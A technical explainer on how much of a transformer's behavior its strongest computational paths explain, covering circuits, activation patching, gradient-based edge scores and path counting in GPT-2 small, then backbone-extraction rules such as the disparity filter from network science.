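# How much of a neural network's behavior its strongest computational paths explain

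## Computational graphs, circuits and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which internal computations of a neural network produce its behavior. It often explains a behavior, such as ending a sentence with the right name, by a circuit, a small part of the network that researchers propose accounts for that behavior. To find a circuit, researchers treat the network's output as a sum of signals that travel along different paths through its components. They keep the strongest paths and set the rest aside. Experiments can partly answer how much of the behavior the strong paths explain and what the discarded ones might still do. Most of these experiments study transformer language models, and a large share use a single model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, so researchers can test it piece by piece.

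### From tokens to scores

A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For each token the model looks up a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. This vector is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each component of the network computes an output from the stream's current value and adds it to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the components so far.

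The components are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head brings in information from other positions in the text. It assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately and passes its input through a nonlinear function. Researchers say that components "read from" the stream when they multiply it by a learned matrix, and "write to" it when they add a vector to it. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads that run in parallel, followed by one MLP layer.

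After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Because everything adds up, one can multiply out the whole computation into separate terms. For a model with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues obtain

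$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right)$$

where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_U$ turns vectors into logits, $A^h$ holds the attention weights of head $h$, and $W_{OV}^h$ determines what that head copies. The left side of each $\otimes$ specifies between which positions information moves, and the right side what happens to it. The first term is the path that bypasses every head. It can only use the current token to guess the next one ("Barack", then "Obama"). Each of the other terms is a path through one head.

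The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can skip the attention heads or go through one of the twelve, and can then skip the MLP layer or go through it. That makes 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths in total, which is too many to examine one by one. The separation into terms is also clean only if one treats the attention weights as fixed, although they depend on the input too, and the output of a nonlinear MLP layer does not divide neatly among its inputs. A path's contribution in a real model therefore depends on how one defines contribution.

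### The network as a graph

Drawing the network as a computational graph is more practical. The components are nodes, and each edge carries one component's output to another's input. A path is then a chain of edges from the input to the logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines the graph so that a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge to it. Each component adds its output to a stream that all later components read, so each node has an edge to every later node.

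They count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and it is easy to see where the number comes from. A head reads the stream in three ways: two of the readings (the query and the key) set the attention weights and the third (the value) supplies the content to copy. The graph keeps these three inputs apart. That gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output. (With the three inputs kept apart, the number of paths rises to about $3 \times 10^{22}$.)

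The size of the nodes is a modelling choice, as Khadka (2026) notes in *MechRL*. A node can be a whole layer, an attention head, a head at one position in the sentence, or a single neuron inside an MLP layer. It can also be a learned feature, which is a direction in the network's activity that ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept. To find features, researchers train a second network to rewrite a component's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, with some error left over. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that joins the features causally responsible for an output into a graph. The method in *Circuit Tracing* also replaces the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute trained to approximate them, so the graph describes the substitute model. Finer nodes are usually easier to name, but there are many more of them. A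 claim that two percent of a network suffices for some behavior is therefore clear only if the reader knows which kind of node is being counted.

### The indirect object task

One small task recurs throughout this literature. The prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and goes on "John gave a bottle of milk to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task, indirect object identification, because a simple rule solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. (The circuit they proposed has 26 attention heads and reproduces 87% of the behavior by their measure.)

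That measure is the logit difference, or margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Subtracting cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that the next word is a person's name. The margin also suits the running sum, because whatever a component adds to the stream changes the margin by a roughly fixed amount.

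The margin ignores every word except the two names, though. The right name had an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that the model gave the expected name 79.7% of the time. In one prompt from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook for such experiments, "Mary" had a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a margin of 2.74. The word "the" had a logit of 15.38, slightly higher than "John", and changing it would not have affected the margin.

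### Ablation and patching in one run

To learn what a component does, researchers replace its output with some reference value, let the rest of the computation proceed, and see what changes. This is ablation. When the reference value comes from a run on another prompt, the technique goes by the name of activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

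1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt, and the experimenter stores the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt with a changed key word, so that the original answer is no longer right.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the value from the clean run.

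The TransformerLens notebook does this with eight prompts close to the running example. Their average margin is +3.55. The corrupted prompts swap the giver, so that "John gave the bag to" becomes "Mary gave the bag to", and the margin for the old answer falls to −3.55. The notebook then scores each patch as

$$\frac{\text{patched margin} - \text{corrupted margin}}{\text{clean margin} - \text{corrupted margin}}$$

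A patch that has no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the answer scores 1. A patch that makes the margin between the two names zero scores 0.5.

In the early layers, restoring the residual stream only at the second mention of a name recovers nearly the whole margin. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the last word of the prompt, which is the position that matters from then on. Patching heads one at a time identifies a handful that matter in the early, middle and late layers. The MLP layers matter little, except the first, which seems to matter in GPT-2 small whatever the task.

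These results concern the difference between two particular prompts. Both prompts contain two people and an act of giving, so the experiment cannot reveal components that only detect that a name should come next. Other corruptions test other things. For example, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so the margin between them on the corrupted prompt is near zero. To check a whole circuit, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

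Researchers usually replace a component's output with one of three reference values. Zero is the simplest but least trustworthy, because later components may rely on an earlier one's average output, and removing it can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this type of analysis, warns that zero ablation puts the network in a state outside its normal range. The second is the mean over many prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name is present but removes which name appeared twice. The third is the value from one corrupted prompt, as in the run above.

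The choice of corruption can change the findings. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word with adding random noise to its vector. In tests of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, the peak in apparent importance was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. On the indirect object task, the two methods identified different heads, and under noise one head that helps with the task appeared to harm it.

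### Circuits and three questions about them

With these tools one can say exactly what it means to keep part of a network. Let $i_e$ be 1 for each edge $e$ inside the proposed circuit and 0 for each edge outside. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt but set the input of every node $v$ to

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u$$

where $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output in the corrupted run. With every $i_e$ at 1 this is the normal model, and with every $i_e$ at 0 it is the corrupted run. The edges at 0 make up the remainder. They still supply values during the test, but those values no longer respond to the clean prompt.

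*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "the circuit" for a task as an operational term, meaning that the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, select the edges and score the result. In the paper's experiments, different sets of edges often performed the same function.

Discussions of circuits also tend to conflate three properties of a set of paths. The paths are strong if each has a large effect in the intact network. They are sufficient if the behavior persists when the rest of the network is ablated, and necessary if the behavior disappears when the paths themselves are ablated.

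In a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, testing whether a component is necessary can give a different answer from testing whether it is sufficient. If component C gives the right output whenever A or B does, corrupting A alone changes nothing because B still works. A therefore looks weak and unnecessary, even though it is sufficient by itself. If C instead requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behavior, so each is necessary but not sufficient alone. Real networks contain both arrangements. In GPT-2 small, for instance, removing the heads that normally copy the name causes backup heads to take over.

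*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four larger models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. In all four, ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced the score for the behavior to less than a tenth of its normal level. But the sets of edges that were enough to produce the behavior were often large and spread out, so 20 edges can be necessary for a behavior without coming close to explaining it.

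Restoring a single late component in a corrupted run can bring back the entire behavior, because the stored value already contains the results of all upstream computation. This is a weaker result than showing that a circuit is enough to produce the behavior, since a circuit has to compute that value from the input.

### Why the remainder matters for safety

Elhage and colleagues motivated their work partly by safety, since people keep discovering problematic behaviors in large models years after training, and a readable account of the computation might explain or even anticipate them. Researchers now draw circuits for behaviors directly relevant to safety, such as refusal in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026). A reviewer who studies such a circuit and finds nothing wrong has checked only the edges it keeps. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1–2% of a model's edges, which in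 GPT-2 small would leave about 32,000 edges unexamined. Most of those edges may well be harmless, but the test of the circuit gives no evidence of that, because it held them at values from the corrupted prompt and so prevented them from responding to the clean one.

A second limit is that patching supports no conclusions about behavior outside the prompts used, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Even rewording the prompts can change which circuit is found. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found that the sentence templates fell into two groups, with almost no edges shared between the circuits of one group and those of the other.

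Wang and colleagues caused failures on the indirect object task by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the normal prompts. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They used their knowledge of the circuit to devise this attack, which counts in favor of circuit analysis. But some heads inside the circuit also responded to the repeated name in a way the original analysis did not cover, since neither the normal prompts nor the reference prompts contained a second "Mary".

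## What makes a path strong

The edges included in a circuit depend on how researchers score them. They can compare the weights of two components, measure the signal that passes between them on a given prompt, estimate from gradients how much that signal affects the answer, or change the signal and measure the effect. The strongest edges often differ across these four measures, and a strong edge is not always part of a strong path.

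### Alignment of the weights

An edge can carry a signal only if the later component reads some of the directions that the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues measure this for pairs of attention heads with the composition score

$$\frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

where $W$ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes, $R$ is the matrix through which the later head reads, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes. Two random matrices in a stream of 768 dimensions score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. Each pair of heads has three scores, one each for the later head's query, key and value.

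In a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, the score picked out a real mechanism. Some second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They depend on a first-layer head that marks each position with the token before it, and the key scores for this link were high. (The original diagram contained a software error. The corrected one kept the link and added a few others.)

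The composition score requires no prompts, so researchers have used it to map whole models. It works less well in GPT-2 small, where *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that heads known to work together on the indirect object task did not reliably score higher than random heads. One reason is that a head writes along up to 64 directions and the score gives the most weight to the strongest. If a head writes along two directions with strengths 10 and 1, a later head that reads only the first scores 0.995 and one that reads only the second scores 0.0995, even if the second carries the information that matters.

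Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and this made the signal much clearer. In one head that steers a later head away from the repeated name, a single part scored five standard deviations above average. Removing the top-scoring part from a head of this type generally reduced the later head's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

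*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compared the composition score with a measure of how far the two sets of directions overlap, regardless of strength. Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop is a selection effect, because a pair can enter the group by scoring high on only one measure. Still, keeping only the strongest edges would leave quite different sets of edges depending on the measure.

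### The size of the signal

A network's weights show what two components could exchange, but a particular prompt may use little of it. Earlier analyses of attention looked only at $\alpha$, the attention weight on a position. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring what an attention head actually moves by the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, where $f(x)$ is the vector the head would copy from that position.

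Attention weight can be a poor guide to the size of a signal, which also depends on the length of the vector being moved. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, tokens that receive little attention can have much longer vectors than tokens that receive more. For example, an attention weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 gives a signal of size 2, twice the size of the signal from a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. A weight close to 1 can also give almost no signal, because a head that has no matching token often puts its attention on a default token with a very short vector.

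A large signal may have no effect on the answer. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, point out that a network can compute a representation that never influences its output, for example because a later layer multiplies it by zero. A large signal that is identical on every prompt also cannot explain why the model prefers "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another.

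### Scores from gradients

Gradients link the signal to the answer. The gradient of the margin gives the rate at which the margin changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to score every edge at once, a method they call edge attribution patching:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output $z'_u$ of every node $u$.
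2. Run it on the clean prompt and store every output $z_u$.
3. Work backward from the margin $M$ to find its gradient with respect to the input of every node $v$, written $\nabla_v M$.
4. Give each edge from $u$ to $v$ the score

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

5. Average the absolute scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the highest values.

The score estimates how much the margin would change if $v$ received the corrupted output of $u$. A negative score means that corrupting the edge would lower the margin, so the edge supports the right answer.

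Patching every edge of GPT-2 small separately would take 32,491 forward passes for each pair of prompts, while this method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The saving matters more in larger models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly, so it can be badly wrong. When only one key changes, the attention weight on that position is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is a raw score. Suppose $s$ is 7 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the attention weight falls from 0.999 to 0.5. The slope at $s = 7$ is only 0.0009, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.006, almost eighty times too small. Elhage and colleagues warned that when an induction head attends very confidently, its gradient can fail to reveal the first-layer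 head it depends on. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same failure for edges.

Hanna and colleagues reduce the problem with integrated gradients. They convert both prompts into token vectors, $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the corrupted one, and blend them in $m$ equal steps. They then run the model on each blend, average the gradients, and multiply by the same difference as before:

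$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

The paper uses five steps. In the attention example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced values of $s$ (1.4, 2.8 and so on up to 7) predicts a fall of 0.32. This is much closer to the true fall of 0.5 than the 0.006 predicted from the slope at $s = 7$ alone.

The blends also allow measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after a change. In the unmodified clean run, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and plain edge attribution patching would score every edge zero.

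On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found a fairly weak correlation between these gradient scores and the effects measured by real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the scores were on average about twice as large as the measured effects. The method still recovered previously published circuits well, because it only has to separate the important edges from the rest. Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 on all six of their tasks with integrated gradients, and lower ones without. However, integrated gradients agreed more with patching only among roughly the top 50 edges, and did not rank the full set better.

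Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested gradient scores for whole components in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest measured effects, they reported the average error as a percentage of the range of measured effects. They also tried a correction that adds the curvature of the margin, calculated in five small steps between the two activations.

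| Model and task | Error of gradient score | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 56.9% |

The correction nearly solves the problem on one task and barely helps on the other. The tasks also used different corruptions (a swapped name on the indirect object task, a random token on factual recall), so the task alone may not explain the difference in results.

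Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change, so examining the component alone would not have revealed it. In GPT-2, one head in layer 4 had the seventh-largest measured effect on the indirect object task but ranked 27th by gradient score. Keeping only the top 20 heads by gradient score would have excluded it.

### Measured effects

Patching measures an effect directly, but it produces two different numbers for the same component. Write $M(p, r)$ for the margin when the component's output comes from prompt $p$ and the model otherwise runs on prompt $r$, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

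$$\text{removal effect} = M(1,1) - M(0,1)$$

$$\text{restoration effect} = M(1,0) - M(0,0)$$

The removal effect measures how necessary the component is, and the restoration effect measures how sufficient it is on its own. The two would be equal if all contributions added up, so any difference comes from interactions between the component and the rest of the network.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word in a clean run breaks the behavior, so all four are necessary. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back. Restoring the head alone has no effect because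 "Peace" is still missing, so the head has no strength when measured by restoration.

Researchers measure a single edge with path patching, which changes what one component receives along that edge and leaves the other inputs alone. Unlike patching whole components, this distinguishes a case where A affects the output only through B from one where A affects it directly and B merely boosts or dampens the result. In the Nobel example, restoring two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring back the answer. But when researchers start with a clean run and corrupt everything else, they must keep three connections clean, because the link from the head to the neuron must also work.

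Measured effects are the standard for judging the other scores. Kramár and colleagues suggest ranking components by gradient, then patching the top candidates to measure their effects. This removes components that the gradient wrongly ranked high, but it doesn't find important ones that the gradient ranked low.

### From edges to paths

A signal is scaled at each edge it passes along, so a path's strength is the product of the strengths of its edges. When the signals are vectors, the product of the edge sizes is only an upper limit on the path's strength. Even if A writes strongly to B and B writes strongly to C, the path from A through B to C may carry nothing, because B's output to C may not depend on the directions A writes to.

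Paths are easiest to count in a network with skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block and add it to the block's output, as the residual stream does. With two blocks whose derivatives are $J_1$ and $J_2$, the derivative of the whole network is

$$(1 + J_2)(1 + J_1) = 1 + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

The four terms are the four paths, which skip both blocks, go through only the first, go through only the second, or go through both. Each added block doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$. For gradients, this separation is exact even if the blocks are nonlinear, as long as we take each derivative at the values from the actual run.

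Suppose a network has 12 blocks, and at each one 70% of the signal takes the skip connection and 30% goes through the block. The network has 4,096 paths, and a path through $k$ blocks carries $0.3^k \times 0.7^{12-k}$ of the signal.

| Blocks on the path | Number of paths | Share of each path | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 12 | 0.59% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 66 | 0.25% | 16.8% |
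| 3 | 220 | 0.11% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 495 | 0.047% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 792 | 0.020% | 15.8% |
| 6 to 12 | 2,510 | under 0.01% | 11.8% |

The strongest path skips every block and carries about 1.4% of the signal. The 1,573 paths through two to five blocks together carry about 80%, although each carries less than a fifth as much as the strongest path. Each extra block cuts a path's share by more than half, but at first the growing number of paths more than makes up for this, so longer paths carry more in total. The strongest 300 or so paths account for half the signal.

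The edge through any one block carries 30% of the signal, but the strongest path through that block carries only 0.6%. Gradient scores and patching both measure an edge's total effect over all the paths that use it, so a circuit made of strong edges may explain a lot of behavior without containing any strong paths.

This affects methods that trace paths backward from the answer. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) starts at the final representation, keeps the important edges that lead into it, and repeats this one step further down. In the 12-block network, a tracer that kept only edges carrying more than half the signal would follow the skip connection at every block and keep only the path that carries 1.4% of the signal. With a cutoff of 20%, it would keep the whole network. Real networks are less uniform, so a cutoff can be more useful there.

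### How long the important paths are

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) did this kind of count for an image classifier with 54 blocks, or 110 layers. They sampled paths of each length, measured how much gradient reached the input along them, and multiplied that by the number of paths of that length. More than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient along a path shrank roughly exponentially with its length, and almost all of the total gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers). These make up only 0.45% of the $2^{54}$ paths, though that is still about 80 trillion paths.

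They then trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks at each step, so that training mostly used paths of the effective lengths. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, but the difference was not statistically significant.

They also deleted blocks from the trained network. Deleting one removes half of all paths, but it usually made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Deleting ten leaves about one path in a thousand, and the error rose to around 20%. Random deletions mainly destroy long paths. With ten blocks gone, 34% of the five-block paths survive but only 0.04% of the 27-block paths.

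In a follow-up, *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) built a network with 14 layers and ten parallel functions in each block. Its error rate was 6.42%, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two versions of a 110-layer network with about as many parameters. This supports the idea that many short paths can account for most of a deep network's performance. But Veit and colleagues measured the gradient through paths during training, which does not show which paths determine the answer for a particular image.

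Elhage and colleagues devised a test of that sort for their two-layer language model, to see whether paths through two heads in a row might matter in total even though each path looked unimportant. They first ran the model normally and saved its attention weights. In the second run they held those weights fixed and recorded the heads' outputs without adding them to the stream, which leaves only the direct path from input to output. In the third run they added the recorded outputs to the stream in place of the new ones, which allows paths through at most one head. The difference between this run's prediction error and the full model's is the combined effect of all the two-head paths. This effect was small, although Elhage and colleagues expected such paths to matter more in larger models. The test covers only the content that heads pass on, because it holds fixed where they attend.

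### Contributions that cancel

In the 12-block example every path pushes in the same direction. In a real network some paths raise the margin and others lower it. Suppose three paths contribute as follows to the margin between "Mary" and "John":

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| A | +4.0 |
| B | −4.0 |
| C | +0.3 |
| Total | +0.3 |

The model prefers "Mary" by a margin of 0.3, which equals path C's contribution because A (+4.0) and B (−4.0) cancel. Yet C makes up less than 4% of the total strength if one ignores the signs. Keeping only the two strongest paths gives a margin of zero, which doesn't predict either name. Keeping only A predicts the right name but makes the margin thirteen times too large. A small change in a strong path can also change the model's choice. If B goes from −4.0 to −4.4 on another prompt, the total becomes −0.1 and the model picks "John".

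For this reason, Hanna and colleagues select edges by the absolute value of their scores. Keeping only the edges that favor the right answer would produce a better-performing circuit, but it would omit components that lower the model's performance.

Cancellation also makes gradient scores less reliable. A component can affect the answer both directly and through later components, and the two effects may nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues found components in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model whose direct effect was 5.35 or 12.2 times their total effect. In the second case, the direct effect might be +12.2 and the indirect effect −11.2, for a total of +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 9%, the estimated total is about zero and the component drops out of the ranking.

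The proposed remedy is to repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct effect.

Contributions can also cancel across prompts. A head that raises the margin by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Syed et al. and Kramár et al. avoid this by taking absolute values before averaging. The resulting score shows that the head matters, but not whether it helps or hurts on a given prompt.

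## Backbone extraction in network science

Once every edge has a score, researchers still have to decide which to keep. Network scientists face the same decision with flights, trade and food webs, and they call the edges they keep the backbone. They have tried many rules for choosing it, often on the same data, so we can see how much the backbone depends on the rule.

A typical case is the network of US domestic flights in 2006, which Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009) analyzed in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*. It has 1,078 airports joined by 11,890 routes, and each route is weighted by the number of passengers who flew it that year. The average airport has 22 routes, so a drawing of the whole network is unreadable. The weights span six orders of magnitude, up to 1.29 million passengers between Atlanta and Orlando.

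Coscia and Neffke (2017) report in *Network Backboning with Noisy Data* that edge weights in the network of trade between countries span ten orders of magnitude. In all six country networks they studied, heavy edges also tended to lie next to other heavy edges. An edge's weight therefore depends on the size of its two nodes as well as on how closely they are connected.

### Global thresholds and spanning trees

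The simplest rule is a global threshold, which keeps every edge above a fixed weight. Neal (2022), in a guide to the *backbone* software package, shows the rule's main fault with a small invented network that has one cluster of heavy edges and one of light edges. Keeping only edges above the average weight preserves the heavy cluster and removes the light one.

Yassin, Haidar and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation Tool for Backbone Extraction Techniques in Weighted Complex Networks*, applied a global threshold to flights between 382 US airports. The busiest 10% of routes reached only 37% of the airports, and the busiest 40% reached 95%. A cutoff low enough to include the small airports also keeps many unremarkable routes between big ones.

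A maximum spanning tree avoids this problem by connecting all the nodes. An algorithm can build one by adding edges from heaviest to lightest, skipping any edge that would close a loop. With $n$ nodes, this gives $n-1$ edges whatever the weights are. However, the tree loses every loop in the network. If three airports have routes of 100, 90 and 80 passengers between them, the tree leaves out the third route, even if most of the routes it keeps elsewhere carry fewer than 80 passengers. It therefore cannot show that two neighbors of a node are also connected to each other, which is often what researchers want to know about a social or biological network.

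### The disparity filter

Serrano and colleagues wanted a rule that works for large and small nodes alike, so they compared each edge with the other edges of the same node. If node $i$ has $k$ edges with weights $w_{ij}$, the share of the edge to node $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_l w_{il}}$$

The $k$ shares add up to 1. Some will be larger than others by chance, so the method needs a null model, a set of random shares to compare them with. Serrano and colleagues drop $k-1$ points at random onto a line of length 1, cutting it into $k$ pieces, and use the lengths of the pieces as the random shares.

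How often would a piece be longer than $p$? Take the leftmost one. It is longer than $p$ only if all $k-1$ points land to the right of $p$. Each point does so with probability $1-p$, independently of the others, so the probability is

$$\alpha = (1-p)^{k-1}$$

All the pieces have the same distribution, so the formula applies to any of the node's edges. It gives an edge's p-value, and the filter keeps the edge if that p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

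At the 0.05 level, if a node has ten edges, the filter keeps an edge with a share of 0.4, because $0.6^9$ is about 0.01. It drops an edge with a share of 0.2, because $0.8^9$ is about 0.13, even though that share is twice what an even split would give. The cutoff is a share of 0.28 for a node with ten edges, 0.95 for a node with two, and 0.03 for a node with 100. For nodes with many edges, the cutoff is about three times the even share.

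Each edge has two p-values, one for each end. The filter keeps the edge if either one is low enough, which is how small nodes survive. Suppose a small airport has ten routes and 1,000 passengers, 400 of whom fly to a hub with 100 routes and a million passengers. Those 400 are 40% of the small airport's traffic, which gives a p-value of 0.01, but only 0.04% of the hub's, which gives 0.96. The filter keeps the route because of its importance to the small airport.

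A global threshold of 5,000 passengers would delete that route and the airport's nine others, removing the airport from the network. It would keep a route with 10,000 passengers from the hub, even though that number is exactly the hub's average and the route's p-value at the hub is 0.37.

Serrano and colleagues applied the filter at several levels to the airport network and to a Florida Bay food web whose weights are flows of carbon between species.

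| Network | Level | Weight kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airports | 0.2 | 94% | 77% | 24% |
| US airports | 0.05 | 83% | 66% | 17% |
| US airports | 0.01 | 65% | 59% | 12% |
| Florida Bay | 0.2 | 90% | 98% | 31% |
| Florida Bay | 0.05 | 72% | 97% | 16% |
| Florida Bay | 0.01 | 55% | 87% | 9% |

A global threshold that kept a similar amount of weight or number of edges lost most of the nodes. At levels down to about 0.01, the filter also preserved the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbors of a node are connected.

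Still, a third of the airports lose all their routes at the 0.05 level. Some of these airports probably have only one route. That route carries all of the airport's traffic, so the test is meaningless at that end, and Serrano and colleagues keep the route only if it passes the test at the other airport, which a small route into a hub usually doesn't.

### Limits of the filter

The disparity filter helps only if the weights around each node are very uneven and tied to the size of the node. Serrano and colleagues show that if edge weights are assigned at random from a distribution with a finite average, the filter roughly matches a global threshold at $\ln(1/\alpha)$ times the average weight, or about three times the average at the 0.05 level. Requiring an edge to pass at both ends instead of one also makes the filter act much like a global threshold.

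The disparity filter can miss real structure that consists of many moderately raised weights. In another of Neal's examples, 30 people in three groups attend 75 events, and the weight between two people is the number of events they both attended. People have an 80% chance of attending an event of their own group and a 20% chance of attending another group's. One pair from the same group had 17 events in common, and one pair from different groups had 7. The filter returned an empty backbone because each person has 29 edges, and an edge would need about a tenth of that person's total weight to pass, roughly three times the average. A null model that accounts for how many events each person attended and how many people attended each event revealed the groups.

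Miccichè and Mantegna (2019), in *A primer on statistically validated networks*, raise two further objections. First, nodes in many real systems do not divide their weight as uniformly as the null model assumes, so rejecting it may not be very informative. Second, the original method does not correct for the number of tests. On the airport network it runs nearly 24,000, two for each edge. If every node's weights were a random split, about 1,200 tests would pass at the 0.05 level, and the filter keeps only about 2,000 edges. Chance could therefore account for a sizeable part of the backbone.

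The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. On this network, a route from an airport with ten routes would then pass only if it carried at least 77% of that airport's passengers. The correction removes nearly all the chance edges but also many real ones, so researchers more often use a milder one that limits the proportion of false discoveries.

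### Taking both nodes into account

Because the disparity filter considers one end of an edge at a time, it tends to keep links between small nodes and hubs. Coscia and Neffke argue that many of these links are unremarkable, since a hub attracts a lot of traffic from everywhere. Their noise-corrected backbone compares each weight with the amount one would expect from the size of both nodes:

$$E_{ij} = \frac{N_i N_j}{N}$$

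Here $N_i$ is the total weight leaving node $i$, $N_j$ is the total arriving at node $j$, and $N$ is the total in the network.

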